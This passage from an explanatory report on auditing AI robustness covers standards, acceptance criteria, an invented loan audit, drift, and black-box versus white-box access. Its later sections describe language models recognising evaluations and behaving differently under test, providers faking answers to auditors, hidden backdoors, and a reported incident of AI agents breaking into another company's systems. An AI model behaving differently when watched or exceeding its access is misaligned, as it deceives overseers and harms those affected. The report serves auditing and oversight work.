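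| Text | Process review | Metrics evaluation | Vulnerability testing | Adversarial testing | Counterfactual testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Left to other articles | Implied by the duty to declare accuracy | Implied by the duty to resist attacks | Implied by the duty to resist attacks | Not mentioned |
| AESIA's guide | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, with details in a separate guide | Recommended, with details in a separate guide | Recommends a similar check that outputs depend on the right factors |
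| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Requires records that a reviewer can check | Required | Requires developers to identify risks to robustness | Has a section on it | Covers similar targeted tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required, for the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation |
| NIST's framework | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Left to the organisation |
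| *Statement 28* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required | Recommended | Not mentioned |

Counterfactual testing gets the least attention, so an auditor who follows only these texts may never check whether a loan model depends on marital status.

### General rules or rules for each sector?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that general standards can't make Article 15 workable. In their view, the right test depends on the use, the data and the type of model, so a standard written for every system will leave providers to make arbitrary choices. They want general standards for shared terms and principles, and more detailed ones for each sector, listing the conditions that systems are likely to encounter. A public repository would collect suitable tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions without waiting years for a new edition of the standards.

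Their main example compares two studies of image classifiers in medicine. In one, researchers tested a model for detecting kidney cancer against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies used the same measure of performance and similar neural networks, but the tests had almost nothing in common.

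The example is less conclusive than it looks because the two studies cover what the researchers chose to investigate, which may not be everything a hospital needs to know. Attackers could alter X-rays as well as tissue images, and the kidney cancer model also has to work on images from other laboratories. A general rule could cover both attacks and differences between laboratories by requiring the developer to consider every foreseeable condition and justify any it leaves out.

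The Commission's Joint Research Centre favours a small number of general requirements, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. General standards are easier to write and maintain, and they cover systems that don't belong to an obvious sector. If a standard doesn't prescribe a test method, testers can also adopt stronger attacks as soon as researchers publish them. A fixed test would go out of date, and developers would tune their systems to pass it.

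The Centre also wants the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, but Tamponi and colleagues reasonably doubt that one document can be both general and that specific. General rules should probably require a written claim, a justified threshold and a test of every foreseeable condition, while sector standards list the conditions and how severe they get, so that a hospital, for example, doesn't have to find out for itself how much scanners differ. But even the general standard is at an early stage, so few sector standards are likely to be ready by December 2027.

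### Setting a criterion when no rule does

Without a number in the rules, the auditor has to agree on one with the developer before testing begins. Compact's article advises auditors to fit their criteria to the system and the audit's purpose, and to be open about how they chose them, since another auditor might choose differently. The choice should depend on how much harm a failure does, how often failures are likely, how well the current alternative works, and what happens when the system fails.

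A rough calculation can combine most of these. For the sign reader:

expected crashes per year = N × p × (1 − r) × h

N is the number of signs the cars pass in fog each year, p is the share that the system misreads, r is the share of misreadings that a fallback catches, and h is the chance that an uncaught misreading causes a crash. Suppose 10,000 cars each pass 200 signs in fog, a check against a digital map catches 95% of misreadings, and one uncaught misreading in 10,000 causes a crash. If the developer and the auditor agree to accept no more than one crash a year:

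p ≤ 1 / (2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.0001) = 0.10

The system therefore has to read at least 90% of signs correctly. If the fallback, the map check, catches only 90% of misreadings, this criterion rises to 95%, and without any fallback it rises to 99.5%. An auditor who accepts a lower criterion because of a fallback should therefore test the fallback too.

The accuracy of the current alternative can raise or lower the criterion. If drivers misread only 4% of signs in the same fog, a system that replaced their judgement at 90% accuracy would make the roads more dangerous, so the criterion should be at least 96%. If drivers misread 20%, a system with 88% accuracy would fail the 90% criterion, but rejecting it would leave drivers relying on their own, less accurate judgement. It may then be sensible to accept the system for a limited period while the developer improves it.

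Deciding how many crashes are acceptable is a moral judgement that the calculation can't settle, and the developer has a financial interest in a lenient answer. NIST recommends consulting users and affected communities, who for the sign reader would include pedestrians as well as drivers.

Different errors may need different criteria. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects safe videos for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. A shop looking for shoplifters might accept more false alarms to miss fewer thieves, although customers who are wrongly stopped may find that criterion unacceptable.

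The calculation is different for attacks because an attacker decides how often to try. If the shop's assistant pays out £200 on 1% of malicious emails, 10,000 malicious emails could cost the shop about £20,000. If the payment system limits the assistant's refunds to £1,000 a day, the shop can't lose more than that a day however many attacks succeed. The shop could then accept a higher attack success rate, provided the auditor has confirmed that the assistant can't get around the limit.

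A strict criterion also needs a larger test. By the rule of three, the system would have to read about 600 foggy images without an error to support a claim of 99.5% accuracy. If the developer can't collect that many, it could improve the fallback, which would justify a lower criterion, or instruct drivers not to rely on the system in fog.

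## How do the five methods work together in one audit?

Once the auditor and the developer agree on an acceptance criterion, the auditor must decide which method to use first. The order matters because most of the methods need results from another. Without those results, for example, an adversarial tester who can test only 500 sticker designs could waste them all on a kind of sticker unlikely to fool the sign reader.

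### What each method hands to the next

Process review usually comes first. It supplies the exact wording of the claim, a map of the system and the history of the data. Without that history, the auditor can't tell which test cases were in the model's training data.

Metrics evaluation then settles what to measure and what counts as a failure. It's best to do this before running new tests, because changing the measure halfway through would make early results hard to compare with later ones. If missed stop signs are the most serious error, the adversarial tester should try to make the system miss stop signs and shouldn't count misread parking signs as successes.

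Vulnerability testing narrows the search for attacks. If it shows that the camera's update channel is secure but stickers sometimes fool the classifier, the adversarial tester can focus entirely on stickers. Counterfactual tests then help explain the failures. If a sticker stops fooling the classifier when the tester changes only its colour, the colour is probably part of the cause, and the engineers can start by investigating it.

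All the results go back to the process reviewer, who checks that the engineers made the repairs, that the released version contains them, and that somebody repeated the tests. Koshiyama and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which repairs require developers to retrain and reassess the model. Reassessment matters because training a model to ignore stickers may make it worse at reading signs in fog.

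The auditor doesn't have to follow this order strictly. A surprising attack result may justify rechecking the data records, and simple counterfactual tests can start early. But the developer should keep the version under audit unchanged until the tests are finished. If the engineers fix each weakness as soon as they hear of it, the accuracy figure may come from version 4.1 and the attack success rate from version 4.3, and neither version will have had a complete audit.

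### An invented loan audit

This audit and its figures are invented. A lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will keep up their repayments for 12 months, and rejects those predicted to default. The developer claims that version 3.1 makes correct predictions for at least 91% of the people who borrowed in 2024. The training data were supposed to end in 2023, so this is a claim about robustness to a year of economic change. The developer reports an accuracy of 92% on 10,000 loans from 2024. Before testing, the developer and the auditor agree to count only loans absent from the training data.

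**Process review.** The change log shows that the developer retrained the model for version 3.1 and added loans from early 2024. The auditor compares loan numbers and finds 2,000 of the 10,000 test loans in the training data, a case of data leakage.

**Metrics evaluation.** The auditor recalculates the accuracy for each group of loans:

| Test loans | Number | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
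| Also in the training data | 2,000 | 1,960 | 98% |
| Not in the training data | 8,000 | 7,240 | 90.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,200 | 92% |

The model scores 90.5% on the loans that count, so the claim of 91% fails. Version 3.0, which had not trained on the 2,000 overlapping loans, got 90.6% of them right, so those loans aren't unusually easy. The margin of error on the 90.5% is about 0.6 percentage points, and a model with a true accuracy of 91% would score this low about 6% of the time. The auditor therefore can't rule out a true accuracy of 91%, but it was up to the developer to show that the model reached it.

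The auditor also notices that high accuracy is easy to achieve here, because 6,800 of the 8,000 borrowers kept up their repayments and a program that approved everyone would score 85%. The model identified only 720 of the 1,200 who defaulted, or 60%. Missed defaults cost the lender the most money, so the auditor concentrates on them in the remaining tests.

**Vulnerability testing.** The lender checks an applicant's declared income against bank records, but nobody checks the declared rent. The auditor submits a test application with a declared rent of £0 and bank records that show monthly rent payments, and the system accepts it.

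**Adversarial testing.** The threat model is an applicant who would default, can lie in any field the lender doesn't check, and can try 20 versions of the application. The auditor starts with 400 of the 720 applications that the model correctly marked as likely defaults. The attack turns 152 of them into approvals, an attack success rate of 38%.

**Counterfactual testing.** The 152 successful applications contain several false statements, so the auditor corrects only the rent in each and leaves the other lies in place. The model rejects 131 of them again. This shows that it relies on rent, which is relevant to a loan decision. The weakness is that applicants can lie about their rent, so the lender should probably check the figure rather than retrain the model to ignore it.

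The lender agrees that version 3.2 will compare declared rents with bank payments. The process reviewer will have to confirm that the released version runs this check, and the testers will have to repeat the attack. The testers should also try applicants who pay their rent in cash, because the new check might wrongly flag their declared rents as false.

### Writing the conclusion

The conclusion of the loan audit might read:

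> We examined version 3.1 of the loan model in June and July 2026. The evidence does not support the claim that it is right about at least 91% of people who borrowed in 2024. On 8,000 loans absent from its training data, it was right 90.5% of the time, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. The reported 92% included 2,000 loans that the developer had also used in training. Applicants can gain approval by understating their rent, which the lender does not check. In our test, false statements turned 38% of 400 correct rejections into approvals within 20 attempts. A more skilled attacker might do better. All the test loans went to people the lender had accepted, so we do not know how accurate the model is for rejected applicants. We could not inspect the credit agency that supplies some of the data. We did not test loans made after 2024 or any later version of the model.

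The third paragraph is as important as the first. The lender has no repayment records for people it rejected, so even a perfect score on the 8,000 loans would not show how well the model judges those applicants. Compact advises auditors to disclose such restrictions, state the period they examined, and avoid wording that implies certainty about future performance. The conclusion should mention the credit agency because a change in its data could alter the model's decisions even if the model stayed the same.

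### Results that seem to conflict

The loan model is right about 90.5% of borrowers, but an applicant whom it would correctly reject has a 38% chance of being approved by lying. Both figures can be correct because they describe different groups. The first covers everyone who borrowed in 2024, most of whom repaid, and the second covers only defaulters whom the model had correctly identified and who then lied.

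The attack looks much less serious when measured by its effect on overall accuracy. If all 720 of those defaulters lied and 38% succeeded, the model's accuracy on the 8,000 loans would fall only from 90.5% to about 87%, but the share of defaulters it catches would fall from 60% to 37%. An auditor who sees good average accuracy and a high attack success rate should therefore check which cases each figure covers before suspecting an error in either.

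Some conflicts do come from an error. If a vulnerability scan finds nothing and an attack then succeeds through a part of the system that the scan covered, the scan was too shallow or the tester recorded the wrong version. If a model scores much better on the developer's test data than on the auditor's, the cause may be leakage, a difference between the two datasets, or a fault in the auditor's own test. The process reviewer can often identify the cause by comparing the files and settings.

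A buyer might still want one overall score. The simplest is the average of accuracy and resistance to attack, where resistance is 100% minus the attack success rate. Here is how the loan model would compare with an invented rival:

| | Loan model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 70.5% |
| Resistance to attack | 62% | 82% |
| Equal weights | 76.25 | 76.25 |
| 80% weight on accuracy | 84.8 | 72.8 |
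| 80% weight on resistance | 67.7 | 79.7 |

The two models tie under equal weights, although the rival makes about three times as many mistakes in ordinary use. A developer can make either model win by choosing different weights. A lender that verifies every statement would want the first model, but the combined score doesn't show why.

Some findings don't fit into a score. The 2,000 overlapping loans mean that the 92% was the wrong number to use, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a defect and deduct five points out of 100. A lender that knows how many applicants lie and what each default costs can reasonably combine results to estimate its losses, but the estimate will be out of date as soon as more applicants learn the trick with the rent. The auditor should give the separate results alongside any such estimate.

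### How much access the audit needs

The loan auditor could read the change log, compare the training and test data, check predictions against repayments and submit new applications. Few auditors can count on all of that. Koshiyama and colleagues divide access into seven levels and attach a type of robustness test to each. They name the tests without describing them in detail, so the examples in the last column are illustrations:

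| Level | What the auditor can use | Robustness test | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Information about development, but not the model | Checklist | Ask whether anyone tested the model on a later year |
| 2. Model access | The model's answers to any input | Adversarial attacks | Submit false rents |
| 3. Input data access | Also the inputs used in training and validation | Synthetic data | Create artificial applicants who resemble real ones |
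| 4. Outcome access | Also the true outcomes | Concept drift analysis | See whether income predicts repayment less well in 2024 than in 2023 |
| 5. Parameter manipulation | Also the ability to adjust the model's parameters, without knowing its type | Stability analysis | Adjust the parameters slightly and count the changed decisions |
| 6. Learning goal | Also the training procedure and the objective | Stress testing | Retrain the model without data from good years and test it on a recession |
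| 7. White box | Everything the developer knows | Model selection and validation | Check whether a rejected candidate model was more robust |

Concept drift is a change over time in how the inputs relate to the right answer. Measuring it requires the true outcomes, which an auditor doesn't have below level 4. Koshiyama and colleagues give sales forecasting as the typical use for level 1, credit scoring for level 4 and self-driving vehicles for level 7.

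Most of the loan audit would be possible at level 4. Level 2 is enough for the attack and the counterfactual test, level 3 adds the inputs needed to find the overlap, and level 4 adds the repayments needed to calculate the 90.5%. With only level 2, the auditor would have reported that applicants can lie about their rent but could not have challenged the 92%.

The ladder has two weaknesses as a guide for planning an audit. It places each test at a level where the test is possible, which may not be the level where it works best. Adversarial attacks, for example, appear at level 2 but are usually stronger with white-box access. The definitions of levels 2 to 6 also don't guarantee that the auditor will see a change log, so the auditor should ask for development records separately.

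Auditors with more access can also be less independent. Koshiyama and colleagues consider level 7 more suitable for internal auditors or in-house consultants, since outsiders would need agreements on confidentiality and intellectual property. Level 2 needs no data-sharing agreement and is easy to automate, so outside auditors are more likely to get this level of access. A lender could keep some independence by having its own staff run the white-box tests while an outside auditor chooses the tests and repeats a sample of them.

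### Qualitative and quantitative testing

Dutch auditors divide the work more simply, into qualitative testing of the organisation around a system and quantitative testing of the system's behaviour. Compact adopts this distinction from Algorithm Audit, a European platform for AI standards and bias testing.

Qualitative testing includes reviewing governance, inspecting documents, checking whether controls such as access rights work, and reading code to see whether programmers followed the company's standards. It corresponds closely to process review. Quantitative testing has four main techniques:

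- Substantive testing checks the model's predictions on a dataset that the auditor has selected.
- Reperformance runs the model or its training again with the same data and settings.
- Independent testing uses new or adversarial inputs.
- Functionality replication builds a second model to compare with the first.

These techniques cover most of metrics evaluation, adversarial testing and counterfactual testing. Vulnerability testing can be either qualitative, such as reading a list of access rights, or quantitative, such as trying to exceed them. The distinction isn't strict in the Compact article either, which lists adversarial testing as quantitative in general but includes it in a qualitative procedure for the security of its example, a fictional loan system called SmartLoan-App.

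To check reliability, the SmartLoan auditors inspect the performance logs and then re-run old applications to see whether the system gives the same risk scores and decisions. This catches accidental changes to the model, but it wouldn't have caught the leak in the invented loan audit. Running version 3.1 again on the same 10,000 loans, including the 2,000 it had already seen, would produce the same 92%. Compact also suggests calculating some results by hand, which could expose a wrongly applied rule but not an overlap in the data.

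Compact recommends that reports separate procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as substantive testing, from those that support only limited assurance, such as document reviews. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and limited assurance means lower confidence. The distinction is useful, but weaker evidence can still overturn stronger evidence. In the loan audit, an entry in the change log led the auditor to reject a figure that 10,000 test cases appeared to support.

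### Three audits by IQT Labs

Between June 2021 and January 2023, IQT Labs audited three AI tools. The lab belonged to In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. According to Brennen's *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, the teams examined each tool from four perspectives: ethics, bias, security and the user's experience.

The first was FakeFinder, which predicts whether somebody has used AI to manipulate a video. IQT Labs had built it around six detection models from outside developers. In *AI Assurance*, Brennen and Ashley describe three main findings, which came from different methods.

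The auditors looked at the training data for five of the models and concluded that all the fakes in it were probably face swaps, in which one person's face replaces another's. Neither the documentation nor the user interface mentioned this. Users could therefore expect FakeFinder to detect any deepfake, although its developers had evidence for a much narrower claim. A high accuracy score on face swaps wouldn't have revealed the problem.

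The second finding came from comparing error rates. Working with a law firm, the team tested two of the six models for bias. One of them flagged genuine videos of East Asian faces as fake at 6.4 times the rate for White faces. Yet Brennen and Ashley report that the same model passed the adverse impact ratio test for every group except South Asian faces. This test compares how often the model flags videos from each group, and the auditors looked for a ratio above 0.8.

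These results are compatible. Suppose each group has 800 fake videos and 200 genuine ones, and the model catches 720 of the fakes in both. If it wrongly flags 2 genuine videos of White faces and 13 of East Asian faces, the totals are 722 and 733, and the ratio is close to 1. The false alarms barely affect the ratio because it counts them together with the far more numerous correct detections. The actual evidence is limited because the team labelled a small sample, judging people's race and sex from their appearance. The team thought the failed result for South Asian faces might be due to too few examples.

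The third finding was that FakeFinder had two security weaknesses. A debugging tool left switched on gave the testers access to the detection models and their parameters, and a flaw in the programming interface let outsiders run their own code without logging in. The first weakness also matters for adversarial testing, because an attacker who can copy the parameters has white-box access. A tester who assumed that attackers could only upload videos would probably overestimate FakeFinder's resistance to attack.

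The second audit covered RoBERTa, a language model. In one test, the team asked a multilingual version to find the names of characters in novels. IQT's *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models* explains that no bias appeared until the team tried rarer languages, and then only with Saisiyat, spoken by a small community in Taiwan. The team suspected that the frequency of certain word fragments caused the bias. The security testers found that a flaw in Jupyter, a program often used to run such models, could let an attacker read or change hidden files.

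The third tool, SkyScan, collects pictures of aircraft and labels them automatically. The auditors sorted its risks into technical, mechanical and architectural ones, then used ten attacks to judge their severity. According to IQT, the attacks included false GPS signals, poisoned training data and inputs meant to fool the model. Brennen reports that some attacks combined hardware and software, and that the team could design them only because one member knew hardware well. A team of only machine-learning specialists would probably have missed them.

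Brennen and Ashley also give a reason not to rely on attacks alone. IQT Labs and the law firm collected 169 failures of AI tools from news reports published between 1988 and 2021, and 95% were unintentional. News reports may understate the share of attacks, since attackers often try to avoid attention, and the figure predates today's language models. It is still a good reason to spend part of an audit on ordinary mistakes.

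The three audits are evidence that different methods can find different faults in the same tool. They don't show how many faults the teams missed, because nobody repeated the audits independently, and FakeFinder's auditors were colleagues of its developers. The audits may also have had less effect than they could have. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues observe in *AI Evaluation Authorities* that organisations typically perform an audit once and then discard it. They propose keeping the tests from an earlier audit of name recognition, with the underlying data protected, so that others can use them on similar products.

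### Requirements for a robustness audit

Reusing tests would be easier if auditors agreed on what an audit should include. To try to work out what to include, Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records, kept 74 academic studies, and drew 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 to 5.

One requirement is that an audit's protocol state the order of the activities, what each method contributes to the conclusion, and how the auditor will combine the results. For the loan audit, the protocol could have stated that a leak would remove the affected cases from the accuracy figure, and that a successful attack would count as a separate finding. Writing this down early makes it harder for a developer to argue later that good accuracy should outweigh a bad attack result.

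About 81% of all the ratings were 4 or 5, and 78% of respondents gave one of those ratings to the requirement for a protocol. The least popular requirement was to give stakeholders more or less involvement according to the risks they face, and 72% supported it. Written comments led the researchers to add a 44th requirement after the survey, so nobody has rated it. It requires auditors to identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on, such as the credit agency in the loan audit, and to state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

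The ratings are weaker evidence than their high percentages make them seem. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited responded, and about four fifths of the 128 whose answers counted had less than three years' experience of assessing or auditing robustness. More than half were aged 18 to 24. It is also easy to agree that an audit should be well documented when agreeing carries no obligation. Several respondents accepted the general aims but objected to requiring particular tools, such as dashboards or automated checks in every development process.

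Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet evaluated the requirements in real audits, so nobody knows whether following them helps auditors find more faults or reach sounder conclusions. They suggest giving several auditors the same system and comparing the tests they choose, the faults they find and the conclusions they reach. The requirements are useful as a list of things an auditor might forget, but they don't specify how to weigh a 90.5% accuracy against a 38% attack success rate, so the auditor still has to make that judgement and explain it.

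## Why can a system pass an audit and still fail in use?

The invented loan audit covered version 3.1 of the model and people who borrowed in 2024. Even if the model had passed, the result would have applied only to that version and similar borrowers. A system that passes can still fail in use because it or its surroundings change, because the auditor saw too little of it, because it behaves differently under test, or because the audited firm influenced the auditor. These problems can affect all five methods.

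### Data drift and concept drift

Each case a system handles has an input x and a right answer y. The probability of meeting a particular pair has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Data drift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, such as when more self-employed people apply for loans. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), how likely each answer is to be right for a given input, such as when a recession makes people with the same income and debts more likely to default.

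Data drift can lower overall accuracy even if the model is as accurate as before on each kind of case. Suppose the loan model is right for 94% of employees and 76.5% of self-employed people. If 20% of borrowers are self-employed, its overall accuracy is 90.5%. If that share rises to 50%, accuracy falls to about 85%.

A lender can detect data drift within days by comparing new applications with old ones. Concept drift takes longer to detect because the applications may look the same as before. The loan model predicts repayment over 12 months, so the lender might use a failing model for most of a year before seeing the problem in repayment records.

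### A sepsis model in different hospitals

A system's performance can also vary from place to place. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US medical-records software company, released a model that predicts sepsis, which is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so random guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in external validations.

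*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests why these results differed from Epic's own. The model may not have suited some hospitals' patients, and the developers had not compared its predictions with a clinical definition of sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a warning based on the order may come too late to help. The shortfall therefore probably came from both faults in the original evaluation and differences between hospitals.

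Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and they found 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the test supported the developer's figure. On the same visits, the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84.

An auditor who checked only the AUROC would still have missed how many alerts were false and how much the threshold needed to vary between hospitals. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold.

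The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores that early. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model flagged only about 42% of all cases there. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

### When to audit again

Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to reassess a system at planned intervals and after important changes. Each reassessment should identify which earlier conclusions the change might affect, so the auditor doesn't always have to repeat everything. For the sign reader, the triggers might include:

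| Trigger | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Version 4.2 replaces version 4.1 | All the tests |
| Change in another component | The camera compresses images more heavily | Accuracy in fog and dim light |
| New operating conditions | The cars go on sale in Norway | Accuracy on Norwegian signs and in snow |
| New attack | Somebody publishes an effective sticker design | Adversarial tests, starting with that design |
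| Failure in use | Several drivers report missed stop signs | Accuracy on stop signs, and a review of the change log |

Some changes are too gradual for anyone to notice without monitoring. Suppose the developer checks 500 new foggy images each month and orders an audit whenever accuracy falls below 90%. If the true accuracy stays at 91.4%, chance alone will trigger an audit about one month in eight. Lowering the threshold to 88% would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but each monthly check would then miss a real fall to 88% about half the time. Checking more images would reduce both problems.

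Somebody also needs the authority to act on an alarm. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who investigates and who may approve continued use. Responses include pausing the system or returning to an earlier version.

### How much does the auditor need to see?

An auditor may also miss a weakness that was already there during the audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with only black-box access are likely to miss rare failures and backdoors, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and they have to guess which ones matter. They also can't study components separately. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. This matters if the developer later removes the filter.

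White-box access allows stronger attacks and also lets auditors fine-tune the model briefly to see whether harmful abilities return. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but only on the questions the auditor tries. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal values contain any sign of the user's politics. If they don't, the chatbot is unlikely to adapt its answers this way, even on untested questions. Failing to find a sign is weaker evidence, since a better method might find one.

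Cen and Alur argue for black-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They point out that the same training data or training procedure can produce many models that behave differently, so inspecting either one can't establish how the finished system behaves, whereas its outputs are direct evidence. Black-box auditors can also test situations that have not yet arisen and reuse a test when the developer changes the model's design, all without learning trade secrets.

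The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as a minimum that won't be enough for every audit. But they think full access is often unnecessary, because auditors running a large-scale programme can't tailor each audit to the details of the system. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access whenever an audit needs to be especially rigorous.

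In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much extra access helps. They trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks and varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network.

In one task, the network estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the network was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

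In another task, the network had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. When it saw only the model's yes-or-no outputs, it did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers raised its average AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. A network trained on 100 conversations with access to one internal layer did slightly better than one trained on 3,000 with no access to layers (AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.90). However, even with the most data and access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. More access sometimes made results on new kinds of lies worse.

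The first two tasks used simulated classifiers with five inputs each, so the figures may not apply to commercial systems. The results still suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. An auditor who trusts a lender's answers can measure a gap in approval rates from outputs alone, but one who suspects the lender of altering them needs more access.

Developers worry that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities, or use software that runs their analyses without letting them copy the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders currently need the developer's consent to access the most advanced systems.

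### Systems that behave differently under test

A black-box audit reliably shows how an AI system would behave in practice only if the system can't distinguish a test from ordinary use, or doesn't respond differently when it does. Cen and Alur's claim that the results of such audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice depends on this condition. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise official emissions tests, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which made the case public in 2015. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't describe normal driving. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

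A company that answers an auditor's queries can cheat by changing a few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that the number of changes needed depends on the size of the smallest group in the test. Suppose an auditor submits loan applications from 900 people in one group and 100 in another. The model approves 60% of the first group and 50% of the second, and the auditor will object to any gap above 5 percentage points. The lender can pass by changing five rejections in the smaller group to approvals. With 500 people in each group, it would have to change 25.

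To catch this, the auditor can compare some of the answers with an independent record of the model's real decisions. The chance of finding a false answer follows the same formula as an attacker's chance of succeeding over repeated tries. With five false answers among 1,000, 50 random checks would find at least one only 22% of the time. If the auditor made all 50 checks in the group of 100, where cheating is easiest, the chance would be over 90%.

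A language model may respond to signs of a test without anyone programming it to. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. Awareness doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but it makes good results harder to interpret. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. An auditor will measure a failure rate of 4% if the model recognises a fifth of the tests, but only 0.5% if it recognises nine tenths of them.

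Auditors can make tests harder for a system to recognise by basing them on real tasks and mixing them with ordinary requests. They can also compare the test results with logs from normal use.

### Audit-washing and the auditor's independence

Most technical defences against cheating assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who colludes with the company. A mathematical proof can establish that the auditor calculated a result correctly, but not that the answers used in the calculation came from the real model. A second auditor who independently collected a sample of the answers would make this kind of fraud harder.

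A weak audit can mislead the public even without outright collusion. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term audit-washing for inadequate audits that falsely assure people that a company is complying with laws or norms. One example is the outside assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires from companies that have violated people's privacy. These assessments measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period.

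Publishing the criteria in advance would make this harder, because outsiders could object to a weak standard before the audit began. Someone other than the company should set the criteria, which should include a pass mark and specify what happens after a failure. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors severely criticised the company in their final report two years later. But nothing obliged it to follow their recommendations, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change they wanted. Although this wasn't an audit of an algorithm, a robustness audit without consequences would have the same weakness.

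When a company hires its own auditor, the auditor knows the company can choose a more lenient one next time. Independent selection addresses this problem. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it doesn't. A regulator could ease the usual trade-off between independence and access by assigning auditors and requiring companies to cooperate. Owotogbe and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that each audit disclose who chose and paid the auditor and whether the auditor helped build the system. Readers can then allow for a conflict of interest, although disclosure doesn't remove it.

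Disclosing an audit's scope helps readers see what it left out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. According to Goyal and colleagues, who cite METR's report, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and addressed seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Because METR disclosed these limits, readers know not to treat its silence on other questions as reassurance.

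### Choosing tests as the audit proceeds

Published criteria can help a company prepare for an audit, especially if they include the exact tests. An auditor can instead publish the pass mark but choose the tests during the audit, using each result to decide where to look next. But an auditor who keeps testing until a result looks bad will eventually get one by chance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to control this error.

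Their method treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the sign reader should read at least 90% of signs correctly in every group of images that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that some group falls short. Before each test, the auditor chooses a group, such as stop signs at dusk, and draws an image from it at random. If the auditor bets on an accuracy of 70%, each result multiplies the money by the probability of that result at 70% accuracy, divided by its probability at 90%:

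wrong answer: 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

right answer: 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78

If the true accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, or about 1, so the auditor can't expect to make a profit. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. This holds for any group, so the auditor can switch from dusk to fog after any result. Ville's inequality then guarantees that if every group meets the standard, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The auditor can stop and report a failure as soon as it does, with no more than that risk of a false accusation. Four wrong answers in the first nine would be enough, turning £1 into about £23.

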